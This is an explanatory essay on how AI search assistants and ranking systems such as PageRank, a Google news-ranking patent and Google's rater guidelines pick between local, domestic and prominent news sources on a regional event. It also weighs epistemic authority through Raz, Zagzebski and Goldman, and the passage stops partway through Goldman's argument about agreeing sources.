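# Whose reporting should an AI trust about regional events?

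## The question, and how an AI comes to answer it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about current events by searching the web and summarising what they find. The pages they find often disagree about regional events, meaning those whose direct witnesses and consequences are mainly in one area. The paper in the affected town, the national broadcaster and a global news agency may give different causes, culprits or death tolls, so the assistant has to decide what to say. Which source it should rely on depends on both accuracy and fairness, but the way the software works partly determines the choice before the assistant starts writing.

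In an invented case, armed men attack a village at night. In the morning, a radio station in the nearest town reports 60 dead. A wire agency (such as Reuters or AFP, which sell reports for other outlets to reprint) publishes a story from the capital, 1,000 km from the village, quoting the government as saying 12 people died. By noon, a newspaper in the capital and dozens of sites abroad have reprinted the agency's story. The station's report exists as a broadcast and one short web page in the regional language. Nobody outside the area knows the true number yet. Someone asks an AI assistant how many people died.

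### From question to answer

According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on recent events or on facts that may have changed since its training, and answers from what it learned in training when the knowledge is stable. Last night's attack happened after that training, so Claude searches for reports of it.

Next, the AI turns the question into search queries. ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's words into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. After reviewing the first results, it may send narrower queries, and it may pass along the user's rough location. A question about the village might become the village's name plus "attack death toll". If the first results all quote the government, the follow-up query might well include the word "government",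 which would slightly bias the search toward the government's account before anyone has compared the two numbers. An English query may also miss pages in the regional language.

The rewriting is unstable. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) ran 651 questions 13 times through the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and logged the searches. ChatGPT's model wrote about four queries per question and kept 43% of the user's words. Between two runs on the same day, its queries overlapped by 2.7% and the pages it cited by 15%. Two people who ask about the village an hour apart could easily get answers based on different pages.

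The search provider then returns a list of pages. Fetching documents before answering is called retrieval, and ordering them by scores such as relevance, authority and freshness is called ranking. Both matter a great deal for the radio station. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT's own searches had returned all 22,315 page addresses that it cited, so a page that retrieval misses cannot be cited, however good its reporting.

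The assistant chooses which pages to cite from the list. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages it had ranked first, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Some of this is an effect of position. When Chen and Koudas shuffled the same eight sources, ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers if it came first and 43% if it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such difference. If the agency's story and its reprints filled the top ten places and the station's page sat at rank 14, the station would be cited about one time in thirty at ChatGPT's rates.

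Those rates may not carry over to news, because Chen and Koudas tested small, cheap models on commercial questions about home internet and business software. On politics, health and the environment, ChatGPT cites far more sources, averaging roughly 10 to 20 per answer depending on the topic, according to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines. The station is more likely to appear in a longer list of citations, though perhaps no more likely to supply the number in the first sentence.

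Companies that build on these models can also limit which sources the AI searches. Anthropic lets developers restrict Claude's searches to an approved list of websites or block particular ones. A cautious developer's approved list would probably include the wire agency and almost certainly leave out a small-town radio station.

Finally, the model writes one answer. Google says Gemini combines the search results into a text and returns it with data that an application can use to link parts of the text to particular web pages. But of the 2,848 answers collected in the *Synthetic Sources?* audit, 8.8% had no citations in the text.

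An assistant differs most from an ordinary search engine in this last step. A page of search results can show both "60 dead" and "12 dead" and leave the reader to notice the conflict. An assistant writes a paragraph, which might give 12, 60, "at least 12", or both numbers with the source of each. "At least 12" sounds careful and is consistent with both reports, but a reader will think the number is near 12.

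### How many people get their news this way

Not many people get news from AI chatbots yet, though the number is growing quickly. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on an international survey, reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Young people use chatbots for news more than older people do (17% of the youngest group, 5% of the oldest), and much of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe.

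National surveys word the question differently and get higher numbers. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Of those who ever do, 57% say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. In Britain, one in five people use AI tools to keep up with the news, according to *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator.

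These figures leave out people who never open a chatbot but read AI summaries above their search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes, and *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes. Fewer people would see a summary about an event like the attack, because Google switches summaries off for certain news queries, especially breaking news, and shows a row of news stories instead. On the first morning, the village question would therefore mostly reach chatbots. The summaries may return a week later, when people search for background.

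Minici, Consonni and colleagues estimate in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) that between 1.3% and 5% of queries to AI systems seek news. They put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so roughly 30 to 125 million of those would be about news. This calculation is rough, but only a very large error would make the true number small.

Two habits of chatbot users bear directly on an AI's choice of sources. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, but only 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. Fewer than half of chatbot news users therefore regularly check the original stories, and even that share may be too high because people may overstate how often they click. A third of chatbot news users also ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a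 news source is. That use ranks especially high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, where official and local accounts may well differ.

### Local, domestic and prominent outlets

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse three descriptions of a news organisation. A local outlet reports mainly on, and from, the area where the event happened. A domestic outlet is based in the country of the event. A prominent outlet has a large national or international audience, and many other outlets link to it and cite it. An outlet can fit one of these descriptions or several, as the candidates for the village story show.

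| Outlet | Local | Domestic | Prominent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the nearest town | Yes | Yes | No |
| Radio station in a town just over a border | Yes | No | No |
| Large newspaper in the capital, 1,000 km away | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small political magazine in the capital | No | Yes | No |
| Global wire agency | No | No | Yes |

An outlet can also be all three at once, as the *Los Angeles Times* is when it covers a fire in Los Angeles. The labels describe organisations, and they don't always match how close the reporter was to the event. A wire agency may pay a freelance reporter who lives two villages from the event, while the local station may be repeating what a caller told it.

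Counts of news sources are misleading when researchers confuse "local" with "domestic". In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared the news sources that search engines and AI models return for events in nine countries. They classed an outlet as domestic if it was from the country where the event happened. They identified each outlet's country from its web address ending, registration records and traffic, and checked the 500 biggest news sites by hand. This is a sensible way to sort thousands of websites, but in places they call the result "local news", which makes a São Paulo newspaper local to a killing in the Amazon more than 2,000 km away. The domestic share can therefore be high even when the sources include nobody near the event.

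### Deferring to a source and weighing it

Suppose the assistant answers "12" because the agency reported 12. It has deferred to the agency, which means it has accepted a claim because a particular source made it, without weighing the evidence for the claim. Deference is reasonable if the source is an epistemic authority, a source whose word someone has reason to accept on a question in place of their own judgement. Authority depends on the question, so the radio station might be an authority on how many funerals the district held this week but not on the national budget.

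The political philosopher Joseph Raz gave the strongest account of what deference involves. He argued that when a government's order has authority, it replaces the reasons a person would otherwise act on. His model was an arbitrator. If two people agree to arbitration and then each act on their own view of the merits, they have missed the point. Deferring to an authority is justified when people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than they would by deciding for themselves.

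Zagzebski extended this to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Her two main conditions are preemption and content-independence. Under preemption, the fact that an authority believes something replaces my other reasons on the matter rather than being added to them. Under content-independence, my reason to believe the authority does not depend on what it believes, so I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed that. I am justified in treating an authority this way by my own conscientious judgement that I am more likely to form beliefs that survive my reflection if I believe as the authority does. Zagzebski therefore sees no conflict between believing on authority and thinking for oneself, since careful self-government leads a person to the authority.

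Track records provide a simple argument for preemption. Suppose an agency is right nine times in ten on some kind of question, and the assistant's own case-by-case judgement is right seven times in ten. An assistant that overrules the agency whenever they disagree will do worse than one that never overrules it. Overruling improves accuracy only if the assistant can identify the cases in which the agency is wrong, and it would have to demonstrate that it can.

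The rival view treats testimony as one piece of evidence among others. Some made-up numbers for the village show the difference. Suppose the toll is either about 60 or about 12, and the two look equally likely beforehand. The station is four times as likely to report 60 if the toll is near 60 as it is if the toll is near 12, and the government is twice as likely to announce 12 if the toll is near 12 as it is if the toll is near 60. Together, the two reports give odds of 4 to 2 for the higher toll, or a probability of about 67%. Now the assistant learns that this government announces low numbers whatever happens. Its statement is then no evidence for either toll, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 80%.

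An assistant that took the agency as its authority would answer 12 both before and after learning this. It could use the government's habits only as a reason to stop treating the agency as an authority on this question, and something would have to prompt it to consider doing so. Philosophy papers, including *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), have objected to preemption on other grounds.

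The agency reported only that the government had said 12 people died. It is very probably right that the government said so, but it did not count the bodies itself. An assistant that writes "12 people died" and links to the agency uses the agency's reputation to support a claim the agency did not make. Readers who accept the answer are relying on a ministry's statement, passed on by the agency and then by the assistant. The reprints add no support. Two reports are independent only when neither copies the other and they do not rest on the same informant, so forty websites carrying the agency's text amount to one report of one official statement.

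### Three questions and four answers

People who argue about whether AI should trust the local paper or the global agency are often arguing about different things.

- **Which source is more often right?** Answering this takes a comparison of what outlets reported with what later turned out to be true.
- **Which source is it fair to favour?** Citations bring readers, and readers bring money. A region whose own reporters never appear gets described by outsiders. These considerations would still have some force if the outsiders were slightly more accurate.
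- **Which source does the system in fact favour?** Researchers can find out by asking it many questions and counting the results, although companies disclose little about how their systems choose.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Kerche and colleagues found that all four AI models they tested gave people searching from their own country, in their own language, a smaller share of domestic news than search engines did. They compared sources but did not score the accuracy of the answers, so their result helps answer the third question but not the first. If the outlets that displaced the domestic press were more accurate, the models had some justification for favouring them, whether or not it was fair; otherwise, the models were favouring outlets for being well known.

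There are four main proposals for what an assistant should do.

- **Trust prominent outlets**, because they have editors, money and a reputation to lose, and an assistant that cannot check a death toll itself should go with the organisations best equipped to get it right.
- **Trust local reporters**, because they can reach the witnesses, speak the language and know the place, and have to go on living among the people they write about.
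- **Judge each claim instead of each outlet**, by asking who saw what, how they know, and whether the reports that agree are really independent.
- **Name the sources and let the reader judge**, which in the village would mean giving both numbers, 60 from the local station and 12 from the government by way of the agency.

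## How ranking systems score a news source

A search engine cannot send anyone to the village to count the dead, so it ranks the station's page, the agency's story and the reprints by what a computer can measure remotely, such as how many sites link to an outlet, how much the outlet publishes and how often others cite it. A measurement used as a stand-in for reliability is called a credibility signal. Engineers pick signals that they expect to rise with reliability, but many of these also rise with size and fame, so a high score may mean that an outlet is careful, big, or both. Most of the public record on how this works concerns Google.

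### Links as votes

Google began as a student project at Stanford. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a prototype that held at least 24 million pages and made heavy use of the links between them. Their measure, PageRank, treats a link as a vote for the page it points to, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page that itself scores well. In its usual form, the score of a page p is

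PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over the pages q that link to p

Here N is the number of pages, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The formula models someone who clicks links at random but, 15% of the time, jumps to a random page instead. PR(p) is the share of time this person spends on page p in the long run. Because each score depends on other scores, the computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

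Suppose the whole web is four sites with one page each. A local paper breaks a story. A prominent outlet rewrites it and credits "local media" without a link. Two blogs link to the rewritten version, and the prominent outlet links back to both in a list of reactions. The local paper links to the prominent outlet for national background.

With four pages, every page starts from 0.15/4 = 0.0375. No page links to the local paper, so its score stays at 0.0375. Each blog gets 0.0375 plus 0.85 times half the prominent outlet's score. The prominent outlet gets 0.0375 plus 0.85 times the combined scores of the other three, since each of them links only to it. Solving these equations gives the prominent outlet 0.48, each blog 0.24 and the local paper 0.04, so the paper that did the reporting ranks below two blogs that added nothing to the story.

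Now the prominent outlet turns "local media" into a link, so that it divides its vote three ways instead of two.

| Site | Score without the credit link | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Local paper | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Prominent outlet | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| First blog | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Second blog | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The local paper's reporting has not changed, but its score more than quadruples because another newsroom credits its sources with links. The link does not lower the prominent outlet's score, because all three sites pass their votes back to that outlet.

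The example exaggerates, since a real local paper would have links from the town council, the schools and the football club. It also leaves out time. On the first morning after the attack, hardly anyone has linked to any page about it. Judging from how the formula works, any help a new article gets from links must then come mainly from those its outlet collected earlier, which would favour the agency. According to its guide to ranking systems, Google still uses PageRank in its core ranking, although the method has "evolved a lot" since the company's early days.

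Kleinberg's *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* uses links differently, giving each page an authority score and a hub score. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. The computer repeatedly recalculates both. In the four-site web without the credit link, the prominent outlet ends up with all the authority, while the local paper is an excellent hub because it links to that outlet.

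Kleinberg's method could help the radio station because it looks for authorities on a particular topic among pages relevant to that topic. If pages about the station's district tend to link to the station, it could be the leading authority on the district even if it ranks very low across the whole web.

### A patent for scoring newsrooms

Links give little direct information about a newsroom. In 2003, three Google engineers applied for a US patent on scoring news organisations themselves, which was granted in 2009 as *Systems and methods for improving the ranking of news articles* (Curtiss, Bharat and Schmitt, 2009). They wanted to solve the problem that a news search can return thousands of results from outlets of uneven quality. They describe CNN and the BBC as widely regarded for accuracy and professionalism and say hometown outlets "may be of lower quality", but give no evidence for this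 comparison. They propose giving each outlet a quality score, called its source rank, based on some or all of 13 measures.

| Measure | How a computer could obtain it | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Distinct articles or original sentences in a week or month | Size |
| Article length | Average words or sentences per article | Long articles |
| Importance of coverage | For each article, the number of other articles on the same story, added up | Size, and covering big stories |
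| Breaking news | Time between the first report and the outlet's own | Speed |
| Usage | Clicks from the news search page, adjusted for how often readers saw the link | Familiarity |
| Human opinion | Reader polls, prizes, evaluators' scores, the outlet's age | Reputation and fame |
| Circulation | Published web traffic or print circulation | Size |
| Staff | Number of different bylines | Size |
| Bureaus | Number of news bureaus | Size |
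| Original names | People, places and organisations missing from earlier articles on the story | Original reporting |
| Breadth | Number of topics or sections | Size |
| International reach | Countries that visitors or links come from | Size |
| Writing style | Automatic checks of spelling, grammar and reading level | Polish |

Of the 13 factors, seven measure size or reach, two (usage and human opinion) tend to favor outlets people already know, and only four clearly measure something else.

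The importance of coverage measure penalizes local outlets the most. Suppose the station publishes 30 stories in a week, and 29 of them add nothing to its score because no other outlet covers them. If 40 other distinct articles cover the remaining story, the attack, the station gets 40 points for the week. A newspaper in the capital that runs 50 stories, each also covered by 100 other articles, gets 5,000. A local outlet is most useful when nobody else is covering a story, but this measure gives it no points for that story. The patent's first claim, which legally defines the invention, requires this measure, while most of the other measures are alternatives.

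The measure of original names, by contrast, can favor the station over the agency. If the station names three of the dead and no earlier article has done so, it earns credit for them. The agency's story, quoting a ministry in the capital, may contain no new names except the minister's. Of the measures listed, this is probably the closest to a test of whether a reporter spoke to anyone, though an outlet could also score well by inventing names.

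The breaking-news measure should help the station too, since it published first. In one version, the first article scores log 3 and an article that appears t hours later scores log(3/t), falling to zero after three hours. Under this formula, a rewrite published half an hour later scores log 6, more than the original, which is presumably a slip. Curtiss and colleagues also offer a version that uses the order of publication. They suggest multiplying the result by a factor that grows with the number of articles on the story, so a scoop scores higher if other newsrooms follow it up.

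The patent describes several ways to combine the measures. The computer might multiply each measure by a weight and add the results, possibly after putting all the measures on a scale from 0 to 1, or it might average an outlet's rank on each. It might also use only an outlet's five best measures, so that missing data don't lower its score. The outlet would still need at least one good result on a measure related to size or fame.

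The last step is to combine this source rank with the article's ordinary search score. In an example from Curtiss and colleagues, the new score is 0.8 times the old score plus 0.2 times the source rank. Suppose the station's page matches the question better, with an old score of 0.90 against 0.75 for the agency's story, but the station's source rank is 0.10 and the agency's is 0.95. The station's new score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the agency's is 0.60 + 0.19 = 0.79, so the agency's story now ranks higher. With these source ranks, the station would stay ahead only if its old score were more than 0.21 higher than the agency's.

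A small station might do better if it is missing from the database than if it is listed there as small. Under the patent, the search engine may leave the ranking of an unlisted outlet's articles unchanged.

The patent doesn't show what Google News actually does, because companies never use some of the ideas they patent and later drop others. When the application became public, Search Engine Watch's *Google News Patent & What May (Or May Not) Be Happening* pointed out that Google might already be using all, some or none of the ideas in it. A search analyst writing in *google news rankings and quality scores for news sources* doubted that CNN or the BBC is generally a better source than a hometown outlet, because a local reporter may have details that a larger organisation misses. The patent does show that engineers at Google once thought staff numbers, bureaus and circulation were reasonable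 ways to estimate quality, and that they wrote down how to calculate it.

### What Google says it does now

Google's current explanations are almost the reverse of the patent. They describe systems that are in use, but give no formulas or weights.

Google names seven factors that influence how it ranks news: relevance, location, prominence, authoritativeness, freshness, usability and the reader's interests. It says its algorithms are not designed to use political leanings, advertising sales or commercial relationships. The Google News help page gives nearly the same list and adds language, and another page for Google News readers also lists the popularity of the content. "Prominence" seems to describe an article more than an outlet, because Google's explanation of how it chooses top stories refers to the prominence of the piece of content and the authoritativeness of the source. A small station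 could in principle publish a prominent article, though Google does not say how it measures prominence or authoritativeness.

To choose top stories, Google first works out which stories matter in a given country and language, "based primarily on what publishers are writing about", and then picks articles for each one. The first step resembles the patent's measure of importance. An attack that only one station reports would presumably not become a top story nationally, however many people died. Once other outlets publish the agency's version, the story qualifies, and the station competes with every outlet that has since covered it.

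Several other systems should reduce this effect. The guide to ranking systems describes one that shows original reporting ahead of pages that merely cite it, and one that hides near-identical pages. The second could help the station by stopping forty copies of the agency's text from filling the results. It would be less effective against forty articles that slightly reword the text, although these are no more independent. A separate rule generally limits each site to two listings among the top results, but it would not stop forty different sites from appearing there.

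Google's *Elevating original reporting in Search* describes a ranking change that lets articles Google identifies as significant original reporting stay in a highly visible position for longer, though it may not always do so. It also acknowledges that original reporting has no absolute definition. In the village, both the station, which broke the news of the attack, and the agency, which first reported the government's count of the dead, could qualify. A system that looked for the earliest article containing "12 dead" would correctly find the agency.

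Google has also tried for years to favour local outlets. In 2016 it began attaching a "Local Source" label to some articles in Google News. Google's *Putting a spotlight on local news sources* explains that the software compared the places a publisher had written about before with the location of the story. Google's example was a site run by a nine-year-old girl who had reported a murder in her home town. A newsroom with one reporter and no bureaus would score terribly on most of the patent's measures, but even a newsroom that small can have a history of writing about one town.

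The label appeared only when a reader expanded the box for a story. Goodwin reports in *Google gives more visibility to local news publishers* that Google later adjusted its ranking so that local outlets should appear beside national ones in places like "Top stories". The current guide lists local news systems that find and show local sources "whenever relevant".

The most detailed public account of how Google recognises a good local source concerns a system called topic authority. Google described it in May 2023, though it had been using the system for several years by then, according to Search Engine Land's *Google announces new topic authority system to better surface news content*. The system helps decide which sources are expert enough for a news search in a specialised area such as health, politics or finance, and Google also applies the idea to places. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google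 Search Topic Authority Ranking System (Not New)* (2023) quotes Google's description of the three main signals:

- **Notability for a topic or place.** Google can tell, for example, that people who want news of high school football in Nashville often turn to *The Tennessean*.
- **Influence and original reporting.** Google looks at whether other publishers cite the outlet that first broke a story.
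- **Reputation.** This includes a history of high-quality reporting and recommendations from expert sources, such as professional societies.

In Google's example, a flood hits the reader's town. Topic authority should move publications that regularly cover the town toward the top of the results, even when larger national outlets also cover the flood. This differs greatly from the patent's remark about hometown outlets.

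The station would probably score well on notability if Google had enough data on who turns to it for news of the district, but most of its audience listens on the radio, which leaves no trace in search data. Its influence score depends on whether other publishers cite it. If the agency had written "a local radio station reported 60 dead, while the government put the toll at 12", the station would have gained a citation from one of the most widely reprinted publishers in the world. The agency quoted only the government, so the station gained nothing, just as the local paper in the four-site web gained nothing from the phrase "local media". The people whose opinions Google could collect probably don't know the station's reputation.

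The flood example also assumes that the reader lives in the flooded town. Google does not promise to show the town's newspaper to someone searching for the same flood from 5,000 km away. The distant reader's case matters more for regional events, because people in the area have other ways to find out what happened.

### What Google tells its human raters

More than 10,000 people around the world rate search results for Google. Google's overview of the process explains that it uses these ratings to test its algorithms, often by showing a rater the current results beside those from a proposed change. The ratings do not directly affect how the rated pages rank. If raters consistently preferred famous outlets, changes that favoured those outlets would tend to pass the test.

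The instructions that raters follow are more favorable to small outlets than the patent is. Under the September 2025 edition of Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines*, news can earn the highest rating for original reporting that reveals information nobody would otherwise have known, provided it is also accurate, meets professional standards and describes its primary sources. The station's story could easily meet the originality requirement, but it would fail the sourcing requirement if it reported 60 dead without explaining where the number came from.

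Google treats prestigious awards or a history of high-quality original reporting as strong evidence of a news site's reputation. It tells raters to ignore traffic figures, which the patent counted as a mark of quality. Popularity can count as evidence of reputation only for topics that have little bearing on people's health, money, safety or society. Google puts much of the news outside that group, so an outlet's popularity should not lead a rater to trust its report of an attack.

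Raters may find nothing about a small website's reputation, which Google says is "not indicative of high or low quality". A page can get even the highest rating without reputation information, but raters should then look harder at the page itself, especially on serious topics. This rule is fair, but well-known outlets still have an advantage. Raters research an outlet by searching for what independent sources have written about it. A newspaper whose Wikipedia article lists its prizes therefore has a reason for a high rating before the rater reads its story, while a small station with no such coverage has to be rated on the story alone.

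Google reserves the lowest rating for pages that copy or paraphrase nearly everything from elsewhere with little effort and no added value. A rater who recognised that the reprints were copies of the agency's story might mark many of them down. The station's page has its own reporting, so it would not be marked down for copying.

John Mueller, who answers questions about search for Google, said in May 2026 that these guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports. Google had earlier called them a clear description of what it values when ranking. Both statements can be true if the guidelines describe the results Google wants but not how its software gets them. For example, awards appear in the guidelines and in the account of topic authority, but Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, said they are not a direct signal,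 according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2023). He explained that an outlet good enough to win awards may also do well on the separate signals Google uses.

Google also asks news sites to disclose who they are. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News Article & Site Wide Factors Trust Signals* lists bylines linked to biographies, staff details, editorial policies, contact information, owners and sources of funding. These disclosures help readers spot fake news sites. A large newsroom can easily provide them, but a station in a district where armed men attack villages may have good reason to keep its reporters' names offline. Google says it understands that some publications cannot disclose everything, but it does not explain how its software distinguishes a threatened newsroom from a fake one.

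### What an AI assistant adds

An assistant that searches the web relies on much of this scoring and then makes further choices. Companies have documented some of these steps, but their effects on local outlets are mostly inferred.

ChatGPT relies on outside search providers, so how those companies judge credibility affects the answer before OpenAI's model reads anything. A small disadvantage in ranking can grow at this stage. If a provider's preference for large outlets moves the station from first place to fourteenth, the station becomes about one-twelfth as likely to be cited, based on the rates Chen and Koudas measured for commercial questions.

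An assistant may not benefit from Google's efforts to help local outlets. If it buys its search results from another company, it gets that company's treatment of local news. Even results from Google might lack some of the help, because Google shows local sources partly through features on the results page, such as "Top stories" and "Local news". An assistant that receives a plain list of pages would not see those features. People outside the companies don't know how much of this help carries over to such a list.

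**Language and location.** Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the words of the query, the expertise of sources, and the user's location and settings among the factors behind ordinary search results. An assistant can change the words of the query and may lose track of the user's location and settings. When someone in London asks in English about the village, the model will probably search in English, and the station's page may drop out of the results before any credibility signal is applied. The model could also search in the regional language with little extra effort, but the question gives it no particular reason to.

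The user's location can also mislead a search. ChatGPT may pass on the user's rough location, and Anthropic lets developers supply it with a search. This helps when someone asks about a flood in their own town, but for the person in London asking about an event elsewhere, it points the search toward London, where the prominent outlets are. For a question about a regional event, the useful location is the event's, which the model has to put into the query.

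Search engines and AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers. A publisher can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file on its website called robots.txt, which well-behaved crawlers obey. OpenAI and Anthropic each use one crawler to gather training data and another for search, so a publisher that objects to training and knows the difference can block the first and remain available to people who ask questions.

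Some prominent outlets have chosen to block AI crawlers. *The New York Times* blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August 2023 and sued the company that December. Such blocking could even help local outlets by removing their largest competitors from the results. But small outlets may block AI crawlers without having decided to. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025, and a station with no technical staff might never notice.

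Blocking probably does the most harm to reporting that exists in only one place. If the agency blocks a crawler from its own site, its text remains available on dozens of sites that reprint it, some of which will be open. The station has only one short web page, and if a crawler cannot read it, the assistant will not see the figure of 60 unless somebody else reports it.

**Licensing deals.** AI companies pay some publishers for the use of their work. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, and with the *Financial Times* and News Corp in 2024. In January 2025 the French company Mistral made a deal with AFP, and Google made one with the Associated Press to supply news to Gemini. These are all large national or international organisations, and three of the six deals are with wire agencies. An AI company can get thousands of stories a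 day from one contract with an agency, so it has little reason to negotiate with a station that produces six stories a day.

A licence guarantees access to a publisher's articles, which alone could raise that publisher's share of citations when its competitors block crawlers. It is harder to know whether a licence also raises the publisher's ranking. Google says that licensing contracts do not affect how Google News ranks articles, although a reader's own subscription to a publisher does raise that publisher's content. That statement does not cover AI assistants, from Google or anyone else. If an assistant ranked outlets higher because they were licensed, the reason would be commercial, and a reader who saw only the citation could not tell this from a judgement of quality.

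**The model's own choice.** Finally, the model selects which of the retrieved pages to use. It receives the text, usually with a title and a web address, and may recognise the outlet's name from training. Its training data probably contained the names of the big agencies many millions of times, often in sentences that treat them as reliable, and the station's name a handful of times or never. This very likely affects its choice, but finding out how requires experiments. Google's engineers can in principle look up the score their system gives a newspaper and change a weight they think is unfair. A language model doesn't keep a table of scores for outlets, so even the company that trained it can't look up how much weight it gives the station.

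## The case for trusting prominent outlets

A language model's preference for famous outlets may be justified, even if nobody at the company intended it. ChatGPT gets millions of news questions each day, and when one concerns the village, it has a few seconds to answer and can't phone the hospital or find out who runs the radio station. It needs a quick sign of reliability, and defenders of prominent outlets think prominence is the best one available.

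Reading the reports more closely would be of limited help. Google acknowledged in 2020 that search engines often can't determine from words or images alone whether something is exaggerated or incorrect. Language models have since become much better at reading, but "60 dead" and "12 dead" are both plausible, and a model can't verify either count from the text alone.

### Why prominence might go with accuracy

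A large news organisation has editors who ask reporters where a number came from, lawyers who read risky stories before publication, and a procedure for corrections. A small-town station is unlikely to be able to afford all of this. News agencies also sell their reports to other newsrooms, which could stop buying them if they were often wrong. A small-town station has a reputation to lose too, but only in one district, and a new website has no reputation to lose.

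Prominent outlets are also harder to intimidate from inside the region. The armed men and the district governor may know where the station's reporters live, but the editor who approves the agency's story may work in another country. A threat against the agency's correspondent would probably make news abroad, but perhaps only the station would report a threat against its own staff.

Prominent outlets are also harder to fake. Anyone can build a website that looks like a small-town newspaper, but it is hard to imitate a wire agency with customers all over the world. Suppose 1,000 small outlets are unfamiliar to an assistant, and 900 are honest and 100 are fake. The honest ones are right 90% of the time, the same as prominent outlets, and the fakes are right 10% of the time. If the assistant can't tell them apart and picks one at random, it will be right 82% of the time, compared with 90% if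 it picks a prominent outlet. In this made-up example, prominence is a useful signal even though honest local reporters are just as accurate. The advantage disappears if the assistant learns to spot the fakes.

### Who holds this view

Search companies come closest to trusting prominent outlets by default when news breaks. Google says it has learned that sites with authority and expertise on a topic are less likely to publish false or misleading information, though it gives no figures. Google's *Our latest investments in information quality in Search and News* explains that the freshest information isn't always the most accurate, so the company's systems try to recognise crises and return "the most authoritative information available". By 2020 they could detect breaking news within a few minutes, down from as many as 40, so a local station's main advantage of publishing first might not last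 long. YouTube, which Google owns, links to articles from authoritative sources while a story is developing, when good video may not exist yet.

One of Google's ranking factors, prominence, favours stories that many outlets cover heavily or cite, or that contain significant original reporting. Google treats authoritativeness separately and doesn't say that "authoritative" means famous. Still, an outlet that hardly anyone has heard of will struggle to look authoritative on the first morning of a story.

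The volunteer editors of English-language Wikipedia have adopted a rule close to this position. They generally treat reporting from well-established news outlets as reliable for statements of fact, and reporting from less-established outlets as less reliable. They reason that the more people a publication has checking facts, considering legal problems and scrutinising the writing, the more reliable it is. An editor writing about the village would probably cite the agency.

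The rule limits how far editors defer to prominent outlets. An outlet can be reliable for one fact and not for another, and even the top rating in Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* covers an outlet only "in its areas of expertise". Reprints of a wire story don't count as several sources, and breaking news is sometimes too new to use. In 2017 the editors banned most uses of the *Daily Mail* because of its reputation for poor fact-checking and fabrication, even though it is one of Britain's best-known newspapers.

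Some researchers who compile data on political violence support part of the case. In *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data*, Miller, Kishi and colleagues (2022) draw on their work on two large databases. They write that international media are generally less open to partisan influence and easier to obtain. Highly partisan sources may leave out violence by their political allies, and some states suppress journalism altogether. But Miller and colleagues don't recommend relying on international media, because these outlets concentrate on cities and major events, and adding more of them would mostly add reports of the same events.

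In *The Epistemology of the Internet and the Regulation of Speech in America*, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter (2022) points out that people depend on epistemic authorities for almost everything they know beyond their own experience, and need someone to tell them who those authorities are. Leiter thinks *The New York Times* has done this fairly well, despite its political biases, by treating leading scientists as authorities on subjects such as climate change and evolution. This defends the *Times* as a guide to experts, and a newspaper can identify scientific experts by looking up who belongs to the National Academy of Sciences. That check isn't available for regional events, because no academy certifies the people who count bodies in a village.

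### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none solid enough to judge the experts by, and so has to judge the experts themselves. The assistant is in the same position, because it has no view of its own about the death toll. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

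1. the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments by "meta-experts", meaning people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

Prominence doesn't supply the first kind. An argument can help a novice directly if the novice can check its premises and see that they support the conclusion. It can also help indirectly, because if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that suggests the first knows more. In the village, the most useful report would give its basis, such as the names of the dead or a hospital count, and either outlet could publish that. The agency does at least say its number came from the government. But Goldman warns that people can mistake polish for knowledge, and an assistant could easily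 do so when comparing the agency's fluent English with a rough translation of the station's page.

Agreement seems to favour the agency, since dozens of sites repeat its number. Goldman used probability theory to show why this may be worth nothing. Suppose outlet X reports that 12 people died, and outlet Y then reports the same. What Y adds depends on this ratio:

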